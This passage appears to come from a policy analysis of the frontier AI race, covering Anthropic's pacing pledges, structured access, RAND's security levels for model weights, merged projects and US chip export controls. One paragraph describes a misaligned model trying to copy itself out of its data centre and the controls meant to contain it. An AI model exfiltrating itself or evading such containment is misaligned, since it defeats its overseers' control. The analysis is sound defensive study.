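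Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous model that needs six months of safety work. With an eight-month lead, it would finish the work and still be first. With a three-month lead, it would have to delay for three months and could then proceed with half the safety work done. If it were level with a rival, it could proceed immediately. Armstrong and colleagues assumed similar behaviour in their model, where a leader's caution grows with its lead. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, which is when the risk in their model is highest.

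Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to the policy text quoted by PC Gamer. The careful developers would then lose their ability to do safety research.

This argument is partly right. A company that is behind usually can't stop the leader by stopping itself, and its researchers may learn less once they no longer have frontier models to study. But the argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it, and Tan's developers believe the same of themselves as they hurry to release. Any company could adopt the same rule for the same reason. If all of them did, none would have promised to stop in a close race, even if every one of them thought the next model was dangerous.

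The rule also gives people who trust Anthropic a safety reason to lengthen its lead, since a longer lead means a longer promised delay. That reason depends on this particular company keeping its promise. The condition is hard to apply because Anthropic can't see what its rivals have not released.

Anthropic has gone further than the rule seems to require, since it delayed pretraining in a close race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise does not mention a lead. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the company would recognise this in time and then act on it. The two promises cover different situations, because a company could think that safe AI was possible in general and still be about to train a model that it did not know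 how to make safe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that coordinating to slow down would give developers more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Every developer would slow down together, so the gaps between them would stay about the same. It is sensible for a company in a close race to want this, but it is nearly the opposite of using up a lead to work on safety.

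Amodei also values a lead for the influence it brings. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead, but concedes that it also works for one that is behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees has partly succeeded as an example. OpenAI made the same promise, though thezvi finds that the companies have not given evaluators everything it implies. If a company can set an example from second place, influence is a fairly weak reason to help it stay first.

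### Deciding who gets the strongest models

A leader can also use its lead to decide who gets access to its models. The safety case is that Mythos could help attackers as well as defenders, so defenders should have it first. Amodei says the four months gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking abilities. Axios reports that OpenAI also releases some models to selected partners first. Anthropic restricts access by country as well as by purpose, since the costly decisions Amodei listed in October included turning away firms under Chinese control.

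Shevlane (2022) gives the general argument for such limits in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can check who the users are, forbid some purposes, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that proves dangerous. This arrangement also prevents users from copying or retraining the model to get around the limits. The developer loses these controls once the weights are public, because it can't recall downloaded copies. In an early example, OpenAI let outside developers build applications on GPT-3, but it had to approve the applications and banned uses such as spam.

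Shevlane himself objects that this centralises power in developers' hands. They may decide badly who should have which capability, especially when they earn money from selling access, and they may not have to answer to anyone for those decisions.

Shevlane replies, in part, that developers need not make these decisions themselves. Just as governments set the drinking age and shops enforce it, a regulator or an independent body could decide which capabilities a developer may offer and to whom. It could also require developers to give outside researchers access.

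He also doubts that handing out the software would spread power evenly. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. Many tools mainly help those who already have power. Even if anyone could buy modern handcuffs, the police would still have the authority to arrest people, and an employee can't put the boss under workplace surveillance.

These are good replies to the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but they are less convincing as a defence of what happened in 2026. Anthropic itself chose to limit Mythos to a few partners, so the outside rules in Shevlane's answer still have to be built. The handcuffs comparison also fits surveillance better than hacking. A strong hacking tool can work for someone with no legal authority. That is a good reason to restrict it, but also a reason to worry about a company or government that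 has it alone and could, at worst, use it to help seize power.

Structured access can work for any leader, but it probably also entrenches whoever uses it. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one. To prevent this, Shevlane suggests limiting how many questions each user may ask. The limit protects the safeguards, because a copied model might not have them, but it also makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

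Limits on customers also don't restrain the developer's own use of its models, which may matter most if AI systems start to build their successors. In November, Anthropic announced a small restriction on its own use. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as safety research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

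Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of models between AI beginning to improve itself and reaching a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks to the whole process.

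## Security analyses of protecting model weights

If a company holds back a dangerous model for six months of testing and a foreign intelligence service copies the weights in the first week, the company has lost its lead and somebody is running the untested model anyway. A leader therefore needs good security to use its lead for caution, but that security also stops laggards from catching up cheaply.

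### What a thief gets

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, concentrates on weights because they combine the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, and needs only the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorise, and some computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A small criminal group could therefore afford to generate a billion tokens, which would cost less than $5,000.

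In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that someone who steals a model's weights can also undo its safety training. The developer loses control of the stolen copy, just as it does when it releases weights openly.

But the thief does not get the chips to run the model for millions of users, the staff who built it, or the next version. The stolen copy also ages quickly. With open-weight models only about four months behind, that is all a thief gains over what anyone can download for nothing. The public's protection from that thief lasts about as long. (The average may hide bigger gaps in particular skills, such as hacking.)

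A thief's lack of staff may matter less if AI systems come to do most AI research, because the stolen models can do that work. The thief will then mainly be short of chips.

### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop. The table gives the resources RAND assumes for a single attack and one of the defences it recommends.

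| Level | Attacker | Resources for one attack | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
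| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Insiders have less money than the table suggests, but they already have access. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. For example, excellent software won't stop a bribed employee.

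The size of the weights helps the defender. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy over a connection limited to one megabyte per second, while a written answer takes a fraction of a second to send. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, relies on this asymmetry in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* and points out that almost nobody, including the company's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights. But RAND's experts disagreed about limiting connection speeds. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful, and others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

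The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3's defences would stop everyone to believing that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states, so the upper levels are closer to informed guesses. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

The attackers' budgets may already be out of date, because they assume human teams. In May 2025 Thiergart reported that someone had used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Models that hack well let a small group do what used to take a large one, so a developer may have to improve its defences just to stay at the same security level.

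Outsiders know little about how secure the leading developers are. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that none met SL3. By May 2025 Thiergart thought that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, though Thiergart talks to many of the people involved as co-lead of a task force that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The estimate also predates the computing clusters that Anthropic built in 2026 for its most sensitive models. These are probably an improvement, but Anthropic's description of them doesn't place the company on RAND's scale.

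### Secrets that fit into a conversation

A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to these methods, which include model designs, training recipes and techniques for getting better answers from a finished model. It draws on consultation with 20 experts and describes 44 ways the methods can leak.

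A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model. A thief who has chips, data and engineers can apply a stolen method to every later model, but without them the method is useless. A criminal gang would therefore prefer the weights, while a rival developer might prefer the method.

Methods are also much harder to protect, because they exist in code, documents, meetings and people's heads, and someone can reveal an important one in conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At the second security level, the company only has to limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. At the fourth, it restricts foreign travel, limits remote work to approved places and bans coding assistants that run on outside servers. At the fifth, staff may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues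 think companies might need government help with some measures at the top two levels.

Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much. Employees often change companies and take what they know with them. A company could reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its methods, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also mention.

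One safety reason to stop there is that strict secrecy about methods can hold back alignment research that would otherwise help every developer. One of their examples of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They note that an early thief could have used it to make any language model more useful and better aligned. It would have been bad for safety if the inventors had kept it secret.

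### Does better security make the race worse?

Jordan argues in *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that better security could do harm. If anyone could steal any model, few would pay to train one first because they would gain little from it. But if theft were impossible, whoever came first could dominate everyone else, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Each step towards better security should therefore make racing more attractive. By the same reasoning, a state that expects to steal the winner's model has less to fear from coming second.

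The post offers no data, but an example shows when the argument works. Suppose sole control of the best model is worth 100 to the state that builds it and nothing to its rival. If the rival steals the model, the two states divide the 100. Either state can raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points by cutting corners on safety, so it gains a fifth of the difference between winning and losing.

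| What the thief gets | Chance of theft | Value of winning | Value of losing | Gain from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the value | 90% | 55 | 45 | 2 |
| Half the value | 20% | 90 | 10 | 16 |
| A quarter of the value | 90% | 77.5 | 22.5 | 11 |
| A quarter of the value | 20% | 95 | 5 | 18 |

Suppose cutting corners has a total downside of 10 for a state, counting both money and added danger. If a thief can use the model as well as its owner can, better security raises the gain from cutting corners from 2 to 16, so the state starts cutting them. If the thief is short of chips and gets only a quarter of the value, better security raises the gain by much less, and the state cuts corners with or without it.

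This may also answer an objection that Jordan raises. Several governments could probably steal a leading developer's models, so the argument implies that nobody should invest heavily in one, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One explanation is that theft by a government costs investors little, because a spy agency that runs a stolen model in secret doesn't take OpenAI's customers or get the model that OpenAI releases a few months later. Investors may also expect security to improve. Either way, companies already have strong reasons to race while theft is fairly easy, so better security can't strengthen those reasons as much as the two extreme cases suggest.

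States might respond more strongly, since they care about military advantage as well as sales. But their response depends on how likely they think theft is, and they can't observe the actual risk well. RAND notes that the most capable hackers usually stay hidden for years. A leader that doesn't know its weights have been stolen will still value winning highly, and a laggard can't be sure its spies will get in when it matters.

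Hadshar and Davidson expect the opposite effect in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging the projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work). They think better American security would probably reduce racing with China by making the American lead more dependable. If theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, a 50% chance of theft reduces the expected lead to 3.5 months, while a 10% chance reduces it to 6.3 months.

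Both effects are plausible. A dependable lead puts less pressure on the leader to rush, but a laggard that can no longer easily catch up by stealing weights may invest more in its own models. The race models described earlier suggest that the laggard's reaction matters more when the lead is small and the leader's matters more when it is large, so better security is more likely to reduce racing if the leader is well ahead.

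### Protection that helps under any leader

Jordan leaves misuse out of the post, and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for someone who worries mainly about misuse. A terrorist group with a stolen model isn't trying to win the race, so stopping it doesn't make winning more valuable for anyone who is. The benefit is also about the same whether the group would have stolen the model from OpenAI or Google.

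Sabotage is another reason for security, even if the rival has caught up. Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage to grow as AI systems take over AI research, since a few weeks of disruption could then decide who comes first. An attacker might corrupt the training data or damage the model in ways that are hard to notice. The company would then be relying on its tests without knowing that an attacker had altered the model.

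Some of these controls also guard against the model itself. Thiergart wants developers to treat advanced models as possible insider threats, because a misaligned one might try to copy itself out of the data centre. Limiting outgoing data hinders such a model just as it hinders a spy. Thiergart doesn't expect any system to contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but thinks containment could delay its escape.

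Developers are unlikely to adopt all of these measures on their own. Brundage explains that strict security slows research and annoys staff, who can move to a competitor. Belfield similarly thinks companies won't adopt SL4 and SL5 unless the government requires and helps all of them to do so. At some secure government sites, staff go through intrusive vetting, leave their phones outside and work in windowless rooms. An American company also can't exclude non-citizens from a job unless the government requires it.

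If every company must meet the same security requirement, none is at a disadvantage for acting first. The requirement also protects whichever company ends up leading, so nobody has to predict which one that will be. Brundage suggests sharing the cost through public research, for example into chips that keep weights encrypted during use, and through free software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it. He compares this to countries with good controls on nuclear weapons helping others to secure theirs. Any developer could use the results, including one in China if the research is public.

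### What security leaves a laggard

A laggard that can't steal the weights can catch up in other ways, such as distillation, which means training a model on a better one's answers. RAND counts distillation as a form of theft and, like Shevlane, recommends limiting each user's requests. An attacker can get around the limit by stealing an employee's login and resetting the counter. Brundage doubts that a company can block distillation without making its product less useful.

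He also thinks that people exaggerate the effect of distillation. When he wrote, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, nobody had proved that DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on answers from OpenAI's o1. Even if it had, R1 scored below OpenAI's best models on various tests. This is a single, old case, but it suggests that distillation can help a lagging developer stay close to the leader without overtaking it.

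Developers behind the leader also make discoveries of their own. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. At that rate, a developer with half the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about eight months, provided it learned of the improvements or found them independently. How long a secret method is worth protecting depends on how soon someone else finds it, which may take weeks or years.

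Security alone therefore can't make a lead permanent, and it may not lengthen today's leads by much. If China has not been relying on stolen American weights, the seven-month gap is already roughly how long a lead lasts without theft. In that case, security would mostly prevent a sudden loss of the lead later, when a single model might be valuable enough to justify a billion-dollar attack.

### Where entrenchment begins

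RAND's levels are ordered by attacker, which lets us separate most of the neutral benefit from the entrenching one. Going from SL1 to SL3 mainly shuts out amateurs, criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees. None of them is competing to build the best model, so shutting them out barely affects who leads. Industrial spies are the exception at SL3, but a Western company would find it hard to sell a stolen model openly, and it can often learn more by hiring a rival's staff.

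Security measures begin to entrench the leading state at SL4, the first level meant to stop a rival power's intelligence services. Jordan's argument also starts to apply here, because a rival that stole the weights would share the leader's gains. SL4 and SL5 still have leader-neutral benefits, since they make sabotage harder and help contain a misaligned model. They could also prevent a state other than the main rival from stealing a model and using it recklessly.

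Strictly protecting methods entrenches the leader more than protecting weights does. It stops few criminals, since most couldn't use a training recipe, and mainly hinders other developers, who could. It can also keep safety techniques from spreading. For someone who doesn't know who will lead, the best combination is probably strong protection of weights and ordinary protection of methods.

A requirement to meet SL3 is therefore easy to support without taking a view on who should lead. Supporting SL4 for American companies involves some bet on the United States, but the bet is smaller than it looks because the alternative also favors one state, the one with the best spies, which gets every model whatever its record on safety.

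### One project behind one wall

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western projects, partly so that governments can protect the merged project. Forethought gives two reasons why such a project should be harder to steal from: there would be fewer security systems that could fail, and the project would have more money and closer help from the government.

A merged project would also be a more tempting target, so attackers might try harder and start sooner. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it would have more staff and buildings to defend. Hadshar and Davidson can't say which effects are stronger. They expect a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to attack a merged one. If they are right, a merger is a poor way to protect the American lead, though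 it may still keep dangerous models from spreading.

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think that merging AI projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and the merged project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. Their view depends partly on their estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentration of power in return for safety, but would still have to show that a merger makes AI safer. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it does, since China might respond by speeding up.

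Belfield explores a version that spreads control more widely through a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He ranks it against purely private and purely national projects.

| Property | Private | National | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safety | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Resistance to misuse by those in charge | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
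| Feasibility | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The ranks are his own judgements, and he doesn't rank the partnership as the most secure option even though he supports it. Its advantage is that allies and companies could object or leave, which makes it harder for one government to misuse the project. But he expects the American government to make the final decisions, and the allies might find it hard to leave a project that has the best models.

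The partnership would grow by getting the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Belfield estimates that this would reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to about one. Companies outside the partnership could build only smaller models. He would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

Merging the leading projects into one would entrench the leader far more than SL4 does. A company with well-guarded weights can still lose its place to a better competitor, as leading companies have done about a dozen times since GPT-4. A merged project that controlled the newest chips would have no domestic competitor, so a mistake in choosing who runs it would be much harder to correct. Governments could instead require strong security at each of the three or four leading companies and help pay for it. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American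 government couldn't protect several projects, though they say they are not security experts.

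## Trade and performance data on chip export controls

A laggard that can't steal a model needs chips to train its own. Trade data show roughly how much computing power American export controls have denied Chinese developers, but it is much harder to tell how far this loss has held back their models.

### Why a few countries can withhold chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of AI chips at once and need more chips to run the models for users. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think the number could reach millions by 2030.

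Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Even Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has relied on Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea for this memory. The machines that print the densest processors are just as scarce, and American controls cover them too. A country cut off from these suppliers can still make AI chips, but fewer and slower ones. Its developers have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer users.

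Huawei has run into all of these limits. In a study of Huawei's plans to 2030, Epoch AI expects SMIC, the Chinese company that makes its processors, to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC throughout the decade. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each chip, but larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and half of them will probably have to use slower memory. These chips process a user's prompt well enough but are worse at generating the reply, because the model then has to fetch its weights from memory repeatedly. The shortage of fast memory therefore limits how many people a Chinese company can serve as well as what it can train.

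### American rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States first controlled advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

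Few H200s reached Chinese data centres. By May the United States had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

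The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. A data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence for its chips if it gives companies with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials fear that smugglers will divert them. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

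### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about three percentage points.

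The table breaks down China's supply in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| Source of computing power | Period | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | Through 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million, median 660,000 |
| Chips rented from cloud companies | Since 2022 | 670,000 to 9 million |
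| Huawei's production | 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison | 2026 | 23 million |

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate starts from indictments and news reports, which account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, most of them to China. To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that journalists and authorities find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Research on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this assumption.

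Epoch also made a second estimate from the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells. The two medians are fairly close, at 530,000 and 700,000. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips and Epoch estimated 169,000. Epoch took its ranges for sellers and sales largely from CNAS, so this agreement provides less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

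Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the servers may have had no AI chips, but smuggling on this scale through one country fits Epoch's range.

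The amount of computing power China rents is much less certain. Before the November rule, Chinese companies could usually legally rent American chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling, since it would be nearly half of all AI computing power sold since 2022. Even the lower figure would add about a third to what China has at home.

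Chinese-made chips fall far short of closing the gap. Huawei's output in 2026 should be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table shows their results, from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI (2026), alongside two averages from Epoch AI's index of general capability.

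| Models that trail | Models they trail | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | American frontier | General capability | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Closed frontier | General capability | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed frontier | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | American frontier | Several fields | About 8 months |

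The four-month figure covers open models from any country, so it does not measure the gap between China and the United States, even though many of the best open models are Chinese. On hacking, UK AISI found that the gap for open models was between six and ten months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

Epoch's average relies on public tests, which probably overstate how well open models perform, because developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models*, by the researchers who run the private benchmark WeirdML, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy will score lower than the original. A true average gap of five to eight months would fit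 most of this evidence.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much the gap depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether it could turn each of 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. It scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

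The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

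For safety, one success in ten may matter more than the average. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and its weights were due to be free to download within days. A gap of a few months therefore gives defenders that long to prepare before anyone can get a weaker version of the same ability.

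Kimi K3 does better at ordinary work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that it and the newer GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. A developer short of chips may concentrate on the skills customers pay for, which rarely include hacking. Kimi K3 may also have learned its coding partly through distillation from American models, which often refuse to help with attacks.

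### What the gap would have been without controls

There is strong evidence that export controls restrict China's chip supply, and some of the best comes from prices. Before the 2025 restriction, Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, or $82,000 per H100-equivalent. In the Supermicro case, the servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because H100-equivalents don't measure memory, which was the H20's main attraction. But smuggled chips can also sell in China for one and a half to two times their original price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could get enough chips legally.

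Chinese developers seldom complain about this in public, but after the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some banned chips are getting past the controls, and Chinese developers still need American chips enough to go around the law to get them.

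Epoch AI's study of Huawei makes the fullest case that China can't soon replace what it has lost. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch expects this ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same two years, the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte grows from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives about 100, so Huawei's output from Chinese memory alone would still be around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times that much memory through smuggling, the figure would rise only to about 11%. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites Huawei's weakness as a reason for the United States to keep the controls.

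There is less evidence that the controls backfire, and no statistical study seems to separate their effect from that of China's own industrial policy. The best evidence is the growth of Chinese suppliers. Huawei expects to earn $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). *Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, puts China only one generation behind in high-bandwidth memory and predicts that it will have a natural chance to catch up in 2028. Epoch puts the gap at two generations. American officials allowed H200 sales to China partly in the hope that Chinese companies would keep buying American chips and invest less in alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

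Beijing's response suggests that the hope came too late. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, and two-thirds as much as the chips Huawei will make in 2026. China is giving up these H200s for now so that its companies will buy from domestic suppliers. Part of the present shortage is therefore Beijing's choice and would remain if the United States dropped its controls.

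But China would probably have supported its chipmakers anyway. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes Gerard DiPippo of RAND, who expects Chinese governments to keep funding advanced industries even if the economy stays weak. The controls added a guaranteed market, since companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei.

A chip shortage also gives developers a reason to get more out of the chips they have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them, under 4%, for each piece of text it processes. Huawei links 384 weaker chips into one system, while Nvidia's equivalent has 72. But American developers also want to save computing power, so it is hard to say how much of this the controls caused.

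The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a rough estimate is that a developer with a seventh of the leader's supply should need almost two years to match the leader's current model. But Chinese models trail by well under a year. Their developers may rent many chips abroad or learn a lot from American models and published research. American companies also divide their chips among several competing developers and hundreds of millions of users, so no single training run gets close to the national total.

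This suggests that the controls have affected the quality of China's best model less than how many models it can train and how many people it can serve. Without the controls, the gap would probably be smaller, but Chinese developers might still be behind because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, though a shortage of chips could be one reason for that.

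The controls may not have had their full effect yet. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch expects to run out in 2026. The rule on remote access is newer still. The controls are likely to help the United States more than they hurt it if the decisive years for AI come before 2030, but after that China may have a chip industry that American rules can't restrict.

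### Whose lead the controls protect

The controls are about as neutral between American AI developers as assumed in the opening table, and they may leave more chips for all of these developers to buy. The bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, but Kress expects no loss of revenue because other customers are waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Most of the freed-up chips will probably go to American buyers. Five American companies already owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

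The controls favour American cloud companies over foreign competitors, including those in countries that are not rivals of the United States. Under the November rule, American-owned buyers in the five added countries can avoid the new licence if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian company building there can't.

Between states, the controls are leader-entrenching, and their official purpose is to protect American security. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule aims to stop foreign actors from using American computing technology to threaten the United States. CSIS describes a contest over advanced AI, with chips as the means. Americans who oppose strict controls usually share the goal. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors, and Jeffrey Kessler,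 the official in charge of the controls, defended the H200 sales as good for American technology.

Chinese officials describe the same rules as a threat to China's sovereignty and development. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures in November, after other officials had warned that further controls would disrupt supply chains. Beijing also reportedly fears that H200s could contain hidden weaknesses, because they pass through the United States on their way to China.

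None of these arguments shows that either country would build AI more carefully. Kimi K3's weak safeguards are a reason to delay Chinese developers, at least for someone who worries about hackers, but OpenAI's models broke into a real company during a test that same month. An American who trusts American courts, elections and newspapers to restrain a powerful AI company has a reason to favour the controls anyway. That reason would persuade few people in Beijing, and few who doubt that those institutions could restrain a government with a large lead.

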